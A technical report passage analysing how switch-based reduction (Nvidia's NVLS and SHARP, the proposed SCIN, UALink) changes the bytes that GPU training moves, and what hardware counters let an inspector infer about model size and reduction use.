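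Sharded training doesn't always use the switch's adder, even when the server has one. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) describes a design in which each GPU in a server pushes its 16-bit gradient values to whichever GPU owns the relevant slice. The owner adds them and keeps the sum in 32 bits. Within an eight-GPU server, each GPU sends 0.875S and receives 0.875S, the same as in a ring.

### Nvidia's 2020 simulation

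The design behind NVLS predates the hardware. In *An In-Network Architecture for Accelerating Shared-Memory Multiprocessor Collectives* (2020), published by Nvidia, Klenk, Jiang and colleagues simulated a system of 16 GPUs with switches that could add and copy data. All-reduces were up to twice as fast as with a leading software method for large messages, and up to 18 times as fast for small ones. The team estimated that models such as the Transformer, the basis of today's language models, would train up to 1.4 times as fast. They also simulated systems of up to 128 GPUs.

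With 16 GPUs, today's NVLS moves 1.0625S per GPU in each direction, compared with 1.875S for a ring, so the byte counts alone would explain a speedup of about 1.8. The gain for small messages comes mostly from reducing delay. A ring of 16 GPUs needs 30 sequential steps, and for a short message the delay of each step matters far more than the amount of data.

The 2020 study compared two ways of adding data in the switch. In the one Nvidia adopted, GPUs request sums and the switch pulls in the data. In the other, GPUs push their values to the switch without waiting for a request. The switch then has to hold unfinished sums until the last value arrives, and sometimes move them to a GPU to avoid deadlock. Jiang and colleagues say this adds complexity.

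The speed gained from NVLS is a poor guide to how many bytes it saves. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) reports that within one server, NCCL reached 398 GB/s with a ring and 479 GB/s with NVLS, a gain of 20%. If the server had the usual eight GPUs, the reduction in bytes would have allowed a gain of 56%. For a 64 KiB message, however, NVLS cut the time from 24.0 microseconds to 8.8, a larger speedup than the reduction in bytes can explain.

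### Removing the extra trip

Jiang and colleagues regard the trip through the GPU as a basic flaw of NVLS. A load instruction has to return its result to the GPU that issued it, so the switch can't send the sum directly to the other GPUs, even though it is connected to all of them. They express the loss as an efficiency factor of N/(N+1), the useful share of the link's bandwidth in an all-reduce. The factor is 0.89 for eight GPUs and 0.80 for four. It is the inverse of the traffic factor for NVLS, so it compares NVLS with the S bytes that SHARP needs, not with a ring.

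The proposed SCIN design puts a small control unit inside the switch. When the GPUs signal that their data is ready, the unit reads it from every GPU, adds it and writes the sum directly to all of them. Each GPU sends S and receives S for any group size. This is 11% less than with NVLS for eight GPUs and 20% less for four. The number of hops between GPU and switch, including those during the waits at the start and end, falls from 12 to 6. This could at most double the speed for small messages.

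The team built a prototype from five programmable chips, four standing in for GPUs and one for the switch. It completed a 4 KB all-reduce in 3.34 microseconds and a 16 MB one in 2.27 milliseconds, using 92.4% of the available bandwidth. The prototype shows that the method works, but its links carried only about 8 GB/s in each direction, a small fraction of NVLink's speed.

The comparison between SCIN and NVLS comes from a simulation of eight H200 GPUs and four switches. The simulated NVLS matched measurements on real hardware to within 5.5% on average. With data in the same 16-bit format, SCIN was up to 1.8 times as fast for small messages and 1.34 times as fast for large ones. Removing the extra bytes explains a factor of only 1.125 for the large messages. The paper attributes SCIN's performance partly to less congestion inside the switch, where copies made by NVLS share internal paths with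 other traffic.

SCIN can also compress values to 8 bits, which raised its advantage for large messages to about 2.6 times. The team combined the simulated communication times with calculation times measured on an H200 to estimate the effect on running language models. They estimated that the first piece of an answer would arrive up to 1.42 times as fast, and later pieces up to 1.12 times as fast. They concentrated on lightly loaded systems, where communication is hard to overlap with calculation, and used older models from the Llama 2 and Mixtral families. The estimates do not cover training.

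The extra trip can be useful. Language models usually normalise the result of an all-reduce, rescaling the numbers to keep them in a suitable range. With an ordinary all-reduce, every GPU receives the full array and repeats this work. In TokenWeave, each GPU normalises only its own slice, after the sum comes back from the switch and before the multicast store. On eight GPUs, this cuts each GPU's share of the normalisation to an eighth. Together with better overlap between communication and calculation, it made models respond up to 1.28 times as fast. This step would be impossible if the switch sent the sum straight to every GPU, as in SCIN.

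### Number formats

When the third-generation NVSwitch came out, Nvidia listed integers and 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point numbers, including bfloat16, among the formats it could add. Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8*, the manual for its GPU instructions, also lists two 8-bit floating-point formats for Blackwell-generation chips, with the running sum held in 16 bits.

This support is of limited use because 8-bit numbers usually need a scale factor. An 8-bit format can represent only a few distinct values, so software divides a block of numbers by a common factor before rounding them, and stores that factor separately. Suppose one GPU stores 100 with a scale of 0.01, meaning 1, and another stores 50 with a scale of 0.1, meaning 5. The correct sum is 6, but NVSwitch would add the stored numbers and return 150, which means 1.5 on the first scale and 15 on the second.

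To add such numbers correctly, the switch would have to match each value with a scale factor stored at a different address. NVLS can't do this, because it treats each memory address independently. Jiang and colleagues say the same is true of Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin. As a result, three widely used programs for running language models, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, keep their data in 16-bit formats for all-reduces with NVLS, even when the model computes in 8 bits.

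A ring can use 8-bit data because the GPUs do the adding and can apply the scale factors. With one two-byte scale factor for every 64 values, the data shrinks by a factor of 1.94. An 8-bit ring on eight GPUs then sends 1.75S/1.94, or about 0.9S, where S is the size of the 16-bit payload. NVLS, which adds in the switch and is restricted to 16 bits, sends 1.125S, or 25% more than the ring.

An 8-bit ring rounds the numbers again at every step of the reduce-scatter, so errors build up. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on a Llama 2 model's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 5.4721 with 16-bit all-reduces, 5.4755 with an 8-bit ring and 5.4746 with SCIN's single rounding in the switch. These differences are tiny, and the ring did clearly worse than SCIN only at 4 bits, with 5.98 against 5.67.

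The restriction applies only to adding, so in an all-gather the switch can copy 8-bit values and their scale factors without interpreting them. A sharded training job could therefore gather its parameters in 8 bits while adding up its gradients in 16. If S is the size of the gradients and we ignore the small scale factors, each of eight GPUs sends 0.125S and receives S in the two all-gathers, then sends S and receives 0.125S in the reduce-scatter. The total over the whole step is 1.125S in each direction, so traffic is balanced even though the switch does all the adding and copying.

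## Which training traffic shrinks, and by how much in a whole cluster

GPU clusters usually have two networks, and a single all-reduce can use both. NVLink joins the GPUs inside a server, and network cards, typically one per GPU, carry data between servers. A "rail" is the set of cards in the same position in every server, together with the switches they share. According to *DMuon-2* (2026), a single rail has nearly ten times less bandwidth than NVLink.

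NVLS acts on one network and SHARP on the other, so their effect on a whole cluster depends on how a job divides its bytes between the two networks.

### A cluster of 128 GPUs

Suppose 16 servers, each with eight GPUs, train a 70-billion-parameter model using only data parallelism. At two bytes per value, each GPU has 140 GB of gradients, so S is 140 GB.

This is a simplification, because one GPU could not hold everything needed to train such a model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model with 405 billion parameters needs at least 102 H100s just to store its parameters and the related training data. At the same ratio, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 18, so a real developer would shard the model across GPUs.

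The all-reduce has three stages:

1. The GPUs in each server run a reduce-scatter over NVLink. Each GPU ends up with an eighth of the array, 17.5 GB, summed over its own server.
2. Each GPU runs an all-reduce on its 17.5 GB slice with the 15 GPUs in the same position in the other servers. This stage uses the network cards.
3. The GPUs in each server run an all-gather over NVLink, after which every GPU has the full 140 GB.

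With rings, the first and third stages each cost 140 × 7/8 = 122.5 GB in each direction, and the second costs 17.5 × 2 × 15/16 = 32.8 GB. With NVLS and SHARP, the factors derived in the two previous sections apply:

| Stage, in GB per GPU | Rings, each direction | NVLS and SHARP, sent | NVLS and SHARP, received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce-scatter over NVLink | 122.5 | 140 | 17.5 |
| All-reduce over the network card | 32.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
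| All-gather over NVLink | 122.5 | 17.5 | 140 |
| Total | 277.8 | 175 | 175 |

An operator can also have only one of the two features running:

| Switches that add, in GB per GPU | NVLink | Network card | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 32.8 | 277.8 | |
| InfiniBand only (SHARP) | 245 | 17.5 | 262.5 | −5.5% |
| NVSwitch only (NVLS) | 157.5 | 32.8 | 190.3 | −31.5% |
| Both | 157.5 | 17.5 | 175 | −37% |

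SHARP removes 47% of the bytes on the network card but hardly changes the total, because NVLink carries 88% of the traffic. It has a larger effect on time. An H100's NVLink connection can carry 450 GB/s each way and a 400 Gb/s network card 50 GB/s, so the ring traffic needs at least 0.54 seconds on NVLink and 0.66 seconds on the card. SHARP would cut the card's minimum to 0.35 seconds. An operator could therefore gain a lot of speed with little change in the total byte count that an inspector would see.

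If both features were on and the inspector assumed rings, the 175 GB reading would suggest a model with 44 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

Dividing a ring all-reduce into stages doesn't change the total each GPU sends. In a single ring through all 128 GPUs, each GPU also sends 2 × 140 × 127/128 = 277.8 GB, but slightly more of it crosses the network. If the library spreads its rings evenly over the cards, each GPU sends an average of 243.1 GB over NVLink and 34.7 GB through its card.

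The number of servers doesn't affect the total with NVLS and SHARP either. With G GPUs per server, NVLink carries S(G+1)/G and the network card carries S/G, for a total of S(G+2)/G. With eight GPUs per server, the total is 1.25S, and since a ring never moves more than 2S, the saving can't exceed 37.5%. Larger groups of GPUs on NVLink save more. In 16 racks of 72 GPUs, the same gradients would produce 143.9 GB of traffic per GPU with both features and 279.8 GB with rings, a saving of 49%. Only 1.9 GB would pass through the network card with both features.

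If the developer shards the model over all 128 GPUs, each update takes two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter. With rings, each GPU would send 416.7 GB and receive the same amount. With both features on for all three operations, each GPU would send 194.7 GB (53% less) and receive 333.6 GB (20% less). Because all-gather and reduce-scatter load opposite directions of a link, Nvidia's SHARP plugin for NCCL has a setting that lets them overlap.

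### Traffic that switches cannot reduce

A switch can save bytes only if it can add several messages together or make several copies of one message. Xu and colleagues describe which operations each way of dividing up a model produces:

| Way of dividing the work | Main traffic | Can a switch reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All-reduce of gradients | Yes |
| Sharded training | All-gather and reduce-scatter | Yes, mostly in one direction each |
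| Tensor parallelism | The same operations, on activations | Yes |
| Expert parallelism | All-to-all exchange | Generally no |
| Pipeline parallelism | Transfers from one GPU to another | No |

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators, so every accelerator has to send different tokens to many others and later get the results back, an exchange called an all-to-all. *In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026) explains that an all-to-all only rearranges data, so a switch has nothing to add up. At most, the network could help schedule the messages to avoid congestion.

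One possible exception is the traffic for a token that goes to several experts. The switch could in principle copy the token on the way out and add up the experts' results on the way back. But the set of recipients differs from token to token, and if a model picks eight GPUs out of 64 for each token, there are more than four billion possible sets. *EPIC* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for adding up data in Ethernet switches, leaves this traffic to future work, citing among other problems the strain that so many patterns would put on the switches' forwarding tables.

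Reduction in the switches doesn't shrink pipeline transfers or ordinary copies between GPUs, because each has one sender and one recipient, which leaves nothing to combine. Network cards may also carry other traffic unrelated to combining results. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10,000-GPU cluster built at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where training and storage shared one network and each server had a single InfiniBand card for both. A byte counter on that card would include the training data that the server reads from storage.

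Even for an all-reduce, the saving can disappear on the links between switches. Adding up many low-precision numbers requires a more precise format for the running total, or errors accumulate. In a multi-level tree, each switch has to pass that total to the next. Hoefler and colleagues note that switches can cut traffic by at most a factor of two, so a format twice as wide would cancel the gain. One workaround is to use the short format between hosts and their first switch and the wide format only further up. Host counters would then show the full saving, while counters on the links between switches would show little or none.

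Sparse gradients cause a similar problem. Some jobs save bandwidth by sending only the nonzero values and their positions, but the sum needs an entry wherever any of the arrays had one. If each host sends 1% of its values, at random positions, the sum over 16 hosts has entries in about 15% of positions, and the sum over 128 hosts in about 72%. The result coming back down the tree could be far larger than the array each host sent.

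### Mixed traffic

Suppose a share f of a job's bytes comes from operations that the switches can handle, and their traffic falls to a fraction r of what it was. The other bytes, 1 − f, stay the same. The total therefore falls to

1 − f + fr = 1 − f(1 − r).

In the 128-GPU example, r is 175/277.8 = 0.63. If each GPU also sends 185.2 GB of tokens to experts on other GPUs for every update, the total with rings is 463 GB, and gradients make up 60% of it. With both features on, the total falls to 1 − 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.778 of this, or 360.2 GB, a saving of 22% compared with 37% for gradients alone.

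The share f has to be calculated from the traffic as it would be with rings. When the switches do the adding, gradients make up only 49% of the bytes, and an inspector who put that share into the formula would underestimate the saving at 18%.

The reduction also depends on which network carries the other traffic. If all 185.2 GB of tokens went through the network card, the card's total would fall by only 7%, from 218 GB to 202.7 GB, while NVLink traffic would still fall by 36%. An inspector should apply the formula to each network separately. If a job uses several kinds of reduction, each kind needs its own f and r, and the formula subtracts each saving, f(1 − r), from 1.

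### When NCCL lets the switches add

NCCL has several methods for combining data. Hu and colleagues list the operations that each supported in version 2.19:

| Method | Adds inside a server | Adds between servers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | GPUs | GPUs | All |
| Tree | GPUs | GPUs | All-reduce |
| CollNet | GPUs | InfiniBand switches | All-reduce |
| NVLS | NVSwitch | InfiniBand switches | All-reduce, reduce-scatter, all-gather |
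| NVLS Tree | NVSwitch | GPUs | All-reduce |

These methods correspond to the four combinations in the 128-GPU example. CollNet is NCCL's name for its link to SHARP. It has two versions. One exchanges data directly among all the GPUs in a server, and the other passes sums along a line of GPUs and sends the results back along the same line.

The table implies that when SHARP is off, as it is by default, the same hardware could save 31.5% of the bytes in plain data parallelism but nothing in sharded training across several servers. NVLS needs SHARP to continue an operation between servers. NVLS Tree doesn't, but it handles only the all-reduce. A reduce-scatter or all-gather across servers therefore has to use the ring, even inside each server. NCCL 2.23 added another method, PAT, but Nvidia's *Environment Variables*, the reference page for NCCL's settings, lists only NVLS and NVLS Tree as using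 NVLink SHARP.

Message size also affects whether switches do the reduction. In NCCL 2.19, NVLS and CollNet worked only with Simple, the transfer mode that NCCL typically chooses for large messages. Only Ring and Tree could use NCCL's two low-latency modes, which are typically used for small messages. The manual for Nvidia's SHARP library lists a default minimum of 16,384 bytes for streaming aggregation in a general all-reduce, and a maximum of just under 1 GiB. The 17.5 GB slice in the example would therefore need at least 17 separate operations. The minimum would hardly affect the total, because large gradients account for most of the bytes in the example.

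A job's settings are weak evidence of whether it used NVLS. By default, NCCL carries on without NVLS if the hardware doesn't support it or the necessary resources are taken. Users can instead require NVLS, and NCCL then fails to start if it's unavailable. Users can also name the methods that NCCL may choose from. Before version 2.24, NCCL could still fall back to a ring if none of the named methods worked for an operation. Since 2.24, it stops with an error. Nvidia gives several reasons to turn NVLS off, including saving memory and removing a possible point of failure.

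With SHARP, the outcome also depends on whether other jobs have already locked the tree. Nvidia's plugin requests the lock when a group forms, and by default the group holds it indefinitely. The group's traffic factor should therefore stay the same while the group exists, unless the tree fails. But a training job that restarts after a hardware fault must request the lock again and may get a different result. Nvidia also lets an application reserve SHARP for groups above a chosen size, so small groups in the same job may use rings.

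NVLS also relies on a shared pool of multicast teams, the groups to which the switches can copy data. According to Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management*, a whole GB200 or GB300 rack has 1,024 of them. Operators can divide the rack into partitions, so that customers sharing it can't reach each other's GPUs over NVLink, and they decide how many teams each partition gets. Nvidia's rule of thumb gives 908 to a partition of 64 GPUs, but a partition can also have none. Since NVLS needs multicast, GPUs in a partition without teams would have to use another method, and with the default settings NCCL would not report an error.

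Nvidia says multicast doesn't improve performance in partitions of four GPUs or fewer. By the byte counts in the previous section, NVLS would still cut traffic by 17% with four GPUs, but would add traffic with two. An operator who follows Nvidia's advice won't assign multicast teams to these small partitions, so an inspector should expect ring traffic there, even on the newest hardware.

### Hardware from Nvidia and its rivals

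Nvidia is extending NVLink to larger groups of GPUs. Its NVL72 racks use one layer of switches, and Xu and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced a 576-GPU system with two layers, the Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576. If NVLS can add across both layers, the factor for an all-reduce over all 576 GPUs would be 1.002, compared with 1.997 for a ring.

The closest rival in design is UALink, a shared standard for connecting accelerators from different companies, though products are only starting to appear. Version 2.0, published in April 2026, makes adding and copying in the switch optional and offers two forms. In the simpler one, the switch adds up the replies to a read request and copies writes to several accelerators, much as NVSwitch does. In the other, an accelerator sends the switch a description of the whole operation, and the switch does all the reading, adding and writing. By the reasoning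 used for NVLS, the first form should have a factor of (N+1)/N for an all-reduce. The second should have a factor of 1, because the switch can write the sum directly to every accelerator. A switch may support both forms, only the simpler one or neither, so knowing that a cluster uses UALink is not enough to choose a factor.

Offloading can also weaken confidentiality. Xu and colleagues explain that UALink switches normally pass on encrypted data without reading it, but have to decrypt arrays to add them. A customer who doesn't want to trust the switches would have a reason to leave the feature off.

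Ethernet is further behind, which Yuan and colleagues blame on the way the industry is organised. Reduction in the network requires changes to communication libraries, network cards, switches and control software, which usually come from different companies, so a switch maker that invests alone may end up with a feature nobody can use. EPIC is meant to solve this with a common protocol that works with existing network cards and lets switch makers start with a simple version. On a small test network, it made operations up to 1.59 times as fast and training up to 1.38 times as fast. The team also designed the circuit for a switch chip. These are prototypes and don't show that operators are using such switches.

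Some Ethernet-based switches already do arithmetic, but on individual values rather than whole gradients. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes circuits in HPE's Slingshot switches that speed up atomic operations, which update such values in a remote machine's memory.

Xu and colleagues list only reads, writes and similar operations for SUE, a specification that the chipmaker Broadcom started for linking accelerators over Ethernet. They caution that missing public information doesn't prove a product lacks a feature.

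Other systems have no switches that can add the chips' data together. AMD's MI300X platform links each of its eight GPUs directly to the other seven, and AMD's *RCCL environment variables* lists NVLS as invalid for AMD's version of NCCL. Google connects its TPU chips in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. The latest generation, Ironwood, scales to 9,216 chips. Some generations also use optical switches, but these only redirect light and cannot add data.

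On such hardware the accelerators must do the adding, so ring factors are a reasonable starting point. Adding up along one dimension of the torus at a time gives the same total as one large ring, just as the three-stage method did for the 128 GPUs. But on a torus, data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, so a counter on a chip's links would include bytes that the chip was only forwarding.

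### How many large clusters use it

Little public evidence shows how many large training clusters use their switches to add up data. Vendors publish speed gains rather than the number of clusters or jobs that use the feature. Nvidia says that scientific and AI supercomputers use SHARP and that an unnamed large service provider improved its AI workloads by 10 to 20%.

The cloud company Lambda offers SHARP at no extra charge, but customers have to request it, install the plugin and adapt their training code. In Lambda's tests on 16 to 1,536 GPUs, SHARP raised all-reduce bandwidth by 45 to 63% for 128 MB messages. These gains don't measure how many bytes SHARP saved, which depends on the method it is compared with, and Lambda doesn't say which one it used. If the servers had eight GPUs each, the smallest test used two servers, and SHARP would save no network bytes compared with the three-stage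 method but 47% compared with a single ring through all 16 GPUs.

DeepSeek's cluster had 200 Gb/s InfiniBand switches of the generation that introduced SHARP for large messages. But An and colleagues wrote their own library, HFReduce, which adds gradients on the servers' CPUs, because this was faster than NCCL on their hardware. If each GPU copies its gradients to the CPU once and gets the sum back once, it sends S bytes and receives S bytes, the same as with SHARP, even though the switches do none of the adding.

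## What counters on chips and in switches record during an offloaded reduction

The traffic factor for NVLS comes from its design, but it can be checked against measurements in a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Unnecessary traffic in Load-Reduce and Store operations on a Multicast object*. Its author read the NVLink counters on four GPUs and asked why they showed more traffic than the work seemed to need.

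### A reading from four GPUs

The user had four H20 GPUs, each holding a 16 MB array of floating-point numbers. In the first test, GPU 0 used load-and-reduce instructions to fetch the sum of all four arrays. In the second, GPU 0 used multicast stores to write 16 MB to all four GPUs, including itself. The user read the traffic with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line monitoring tool.

In the first test, each of the four GPUs sent 16 MB, and only GPU 0 received 16 MB. In the second, GPU 0 received 16 MB over NVLink even though it was the source of the data. The user called this unnecessary because GPU 0 can read and write its own memory without a link.

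This extra traffic raises the factor for an NVLS all-reduce to (N+1)/N. In the tests, GPU 0 did the work for the whole array, whereas NCCL would give each GPU a quarter of it. With the work divided that way, each GPU would send 16 MB and receive 4 MB in the load-and-reduce phase, then send 4 MB and receive 16 MB in the multicast phase. Each GPU would therefore move 20 MB in each direction for a 16 MB payload, a factor of 1.25, which matches the formula for four GPUs. The figure would be 16 MB in each direction if each GPU's own data stayed in its own memory, and 24 MB with a ring.

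A reading from one chip depends heavily on how software divides the work. If GPU 0 handled both phases for the whole array, it would send and receive 32 MB, while the other three would send and receive 16 MB each. The average would still be 20 MB, but no GPU would show that figure. NCCL avoids this by giving the GPUs equal slices, but other software can use the same instructions differently.

The first test also gives direct evidence that the switch was adding data together. Judging by the GPUs' counters, 64 MB went into the switch and only 16 MB came out, whereas in a ring the switch passes on everything it receives.

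The user tried to remove the extra traffic by leaving GPU 0 out of the multicast group, but the driver then blocked GPU 0 from accessing the group's memory. Load-and-reduce instructions also failed unless every GPU in the group had attached its own memory. So developers have no obvious way to avoid the extra 1/N while using these instructions. The thread shows no reply from Nvidia.

These readings come from one user's report, which gives round numbers for one type of GPU. But they match the derivation in both phases and confirm its least intuitive part, that a GPU's own data crosses its link.

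### What the counters on a GPU include

The nvidia-smi tool has one option that counts "data payload" and another that also counts protocol overhead where the hardware supports it, according to help text that a user copied into another forum thread, *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"*. "Data payload" here means the contents of the packets, not the payload S of an operation. The H20 user chose the first option, which explains the round 16 MB. The user in the second thread, who had an A100, got an error instead of a reading.

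Nvidia's cluster monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), counts NVLink traffic differently from nvidia-smi. Its profiling counters include packet headers as well as contents, according to Nvidia's *Field Identifiers*. An inspector who compared an nvidia-smi reading from one cluster with a DCGM reading from another could therefore find a difference that the training runs did not cause.

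The difference can be roughly estimated from the packet sizes in Jiang and colleagues' model of NVLink. With a 16-byte header for every 128 bytes of data, the 16 MB that each GPU sent in the first forum test would count as 18 MB. The three GPUs that received no data would still have received requests for data. If each request covered 128 bytes, the requests would add up to about 2 MB per GPU.

For another type of connection, called C2C (chip-to-chip), DCGM offers separate counts with and without headers. It describes no data-only counter for NVLink.

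DCGM counts sent and received bytes separately, but Nvidia instructs users to add the two when calculating a link's bandwidth. A monitoring system that kept only this sum would not show the imbalance between them.

On NVLink 5, the version in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, DCGM also reports total bytes and packets across all of a GPU's links. For NVSwitch, it reports the data that each port and the whole switch sent and received. None of DCGM's fields identifies a reduction or multicast, or gives the number of GPUs that took part.

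GPUs in the same group should have similar port readings, so comparing ports can suggest the group's size. But two groups of four GPUs doing identical work would produce the same pattern as one group of eight.

### Why bus bandwidth is not a meter

NCCL's benchmark program calculates bus bandwidth without using any of these counters. It multiplies the payload per second by the ring factor, which is 2(N−1)/N for an all-reduce, regardless of which method NCCL used. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* quotes the source code for this calculation.

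A test on H100s shows how far this can be from the real traffic. In *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall*, Chiu (2026) ran the benchmark on two, four and six GPUs in an eight-GPU server. By default, NCCL used a ring for two and four GPUs and NVLS for six. Chiu also set NCCL to use each method on six GPUs to compare them directly.

| GPUs and method | Payload per second | Bus bandwidth | Link traffic, each direction |
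|---|---|---|---|
| Four, ring | 243 GB/s | 365 GB/s | 365 GB/s |
| Six, ring | 220 GB/s | 367 GB/s | 367 GB/s |
| Six, NVLS | 266 GB/s | 443 GB/s | 310 GB/s |

Chiu reports the payload rates for six GPUs and the bus bandwidths of 365 and 443 GB/s. The other numbers follow from the traffic factors for a ring and for NVLS.

From four to six GPUs, bus bandwidth rose by 21%, while the calculated traffic on each GPU's links fell by 15%. Taking 443 GB/s as a measurement would overestimate the traffic by 43%. Chiu also inferred the physical traffic rather than reading it from a counter, and concluded that it was closer to 266 than to 443 GB/s, which fits the calculated 310 GB/s.

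With six GPUs, NVLS moved 21% more payload per second than the ring, even though it put about 15% less traffic per second on the links.

The error also makes the links look busier than they are. Each GPU in Chiu's server could send 478 GB/s over NVLink, so a bus bandwidth of 443 GB/s would suggest that the links were 93% full, but the calculated traffic would fill only 65% of their capacity. With eight GPUs using NVLS, the reported bus bandwidth would exceed the links' capacity once the links were about 64% full.

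Bus bandwidth can also change when the number of bytes stays the same. Chiu cut the time for a very small all-reduce from 23.1 to 13.7 microseconds by using CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU commands in advance and launch them together. If NCCL used the same method both times, bus bandwidth would have risen by 69% with no change in traffic.

In another test, registering memory with a newer version of NCCL raised bus bandwidth for 16 MB messages on four GPUs from 248 to 329 GB/s. An inspector couldn't tell from that number alone whether the links carried more bytes per second or NCCL had switched to a method that needed fewer bytes. The inspector would need NCCL's tuning log, where Chiu found the method it had chosen. Chiu recommends keeping these logs along with the software version, because a new version of NCCL can change the results on identical hardware.

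Neither Chiu nor the forum user read the link counters during an ordinary NCCL all-reduce with NVLS. Anyone with an eight-GPU server could easily do so by forcing NCCL to use NVLS, running an all-reduce of known size and checking whether each GPU's data counter rose by 1.125 times the payload.

### What InfiniBand switches record about SHARP

InfiniBand ports count traffic whether or not SHARP is running. Nvidia's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields* lists counters for the bytes and packets each port sends and receives. These counters measure the traffic on a link, but they don't show whether the data was a gradient or a file, or whether a switch had summed any of it.

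Nvidia's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* also lists separate counts for multicast packets and for unicast packets, which have a single destination. An inspector can't rely on the multicast count to detect SHARP, because streaming aggregation doesn't use multicast, so a job could add up all its gradients in the switches without increasing that count.

SHARP also has its own counters, which operators can collect with Nvidia's diagnostic tool, ibdiagnet. Nvidia's example shows nine counters for each aggregation node (the part of a switch that does the adding), and none of them counts bytes. Three count data packets sent, acknowledgements sent and packets resent. The other six cover timeouts, discarded packets and similar problems.

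A rising count of sent packets shows that an aggregation node is active, which an ordinary port counter can't show. The count doesn't reveal the size of the payload, because the node sends one array to its parent and one copy of the result to each child. For example, a node below the root that has sent 17 million packets could have 16 hosts below it and an array of one million packets, or four hosts and an array of 3.4 million. Packet size is also uncertain. A million packets would carry about 4.1 GB at InfiniBand's maximum of 4,096 bytes each, but packets can be smaller.

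Another ibdiagnet option gives streaming-aggregation counters for each port. These could distinguish the two cases above if they include packets sent, but Nvidia doesn't list what they contain.

The ibdiagnet tool can also print the layout of SHARP's trees. Nvidia's example lists seven switches on three levels and no hosts, so it shows where the network could sum data but not which machines took part in an operation. Operators can use the same tool to reset the SHARP counters, so an inspector would need to know when someone last reset them.

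### What SHARP's job manager publishes

SHARP's job manager, the software that assigns trees to jobs, can publish statistics for the whole network. Nvidia's *sharp_am Telemetry* lists the number of active jobs and how many requested streaming aggregation. It also lists counts of active jobs grouped by number of network cards and by number of tree levels. A job whose cards all connect to one switch needs only one level.

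Operators have to turn this reporting on. Nvidia recommends updating the numbers every 60 seconds, and checking more often than that returns the same data. That should be often enough to notice a training run that lasts weeks, but not nearly often enough to follow individual all-reduces, which can take less than a second.

The count of network cards is only a rough guide to group size. All jobs with more than 1,024 cards fall into one category, so a job with 1,100 cards looks the same as one with 10,000. The number of cards in a job can also differ from the number in each operation, because each rail has its own stream. In the earlier 128-GPU example, each all-reduce over the network would join 16 of the 128 cards in the training run. Nvidia doesn't specify whether the manager would count this as one job with 128 cards or eight jobs with 16.

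The manager's history may help explain a sudden change in traffic. It includes the number of jobs refused because resources ran out and the number that ended because a switch or link failed. In either case, the hosts may go back to doing the addition themselves.

These are totals without job names, and they reset to zero when the manager restarts. An inspector could probably interpret them on a cluster with one large training run, but would struggle to match them to particular jobs on a busy shared cluster.

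### The reduction counters in NVLink 5

Nvidia's newer NVLink systems may record nearly everything an inspector needs. Nvidia's *Changes and New Feature History* (2025) lists support for "NVL5 reduction counters" as an addition in version 0.8.0 of NMX Telemetry, which collects data from NVLink 5 systems. *Collected Data*, also from Nvidia, refers readers to NVOnline, Nvidia's partner portal, for the list of metrics. An operator can also retrieve the list from a running system.

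A second Nvidia product, UFM Telemetry, has a public list of reduction fields. Nvidia's *NVLink Info* gives only their names, without definitions or units, so working out what they measure takes some guesswork. Each record belongs to one port and has an "mlid" field, which in InfiniBand identifies a multicast group. The main counters come in pairs, one for packets and one for data, and their names match the steps of an NVLS all-reduce well:

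| Counter (abbreviation spelled out) | Likely meaning | Data for a 16 MB all-reduce on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming multicast read requests | GPUs request sums | Little or none |
| Incoming multicast read responses | GPUs send their values | 64 MB |
| Generated multicast read responses | The switch returns the sums | 16 MB |
| Incoming multicast write requests | GPUs send finished slices for copying | 16 MB |
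| Incoming multicast write responses | GPUs acknowledge the copies | Little or none |
| Generated multicast write responses | The switch acknowledges the writes | Little or none |

The amounts are derived from the design of NVLS and summed over all ports and switch chips. If this interpretation is right, the third row gives the payload, and dividing the second row by the third gives the group size, 64/16 = 4. An inspector could learn both without knowing a traffic factor in advance.

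The counters would also help identify the operation, because a reduce-scatter should produce only reads and an all-gather only writes. In the sharded training step described earlier, with two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, the GPUs would send twice as much data in write requests as they received in sums.

Some operations would still look alike in these counters. An all-reduce would produce the same totals as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. Nvidia's MultiShot method, in which the GPUs do the adding and the switch only copies the results, would look like an all-gather even though it performs an all-reduce. Ring traffic shouldn't appear in these counters, so an inspector would still need the ordinary counters.

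One record in the list has room for eight group identifiers per port, and Nvidia doesn't explain whether the counters cover only those groups. A GB200 rack can have 1,024 multicast teams, so a limit of eight could leave many unmeasured. Other fields refer to "up" and "down" ports, which suggests that a reduction can pass through several levels of switches. In that case, the ratio from a switch on the lowest level would give the number of GPUs below that switch rather than the number in the whole group.

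A setting called "exclude_include_self" may be relevant to the forum user's complaint. Its name suggests that a switch can leave out the sender when it copies a message, though this is speculation. If NVLS used such a setting, each GPU would receive S bytes in an all-reduce instead of S(N+1)/N and would send the same number of bytes as before. However, the forum readings show that the H20 system did send the data back to its source.

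An inspector would also need the number format to work out the model's size from the payload. The telemetry has fields about rounding. Nvidia's list for version 1.19.0 named formats such as bfloat16, while the newer list has entries such as "native_16_bit" and "mixed_8_bit". These appear to describe the switch's settings or abilities, not the format of each operation.

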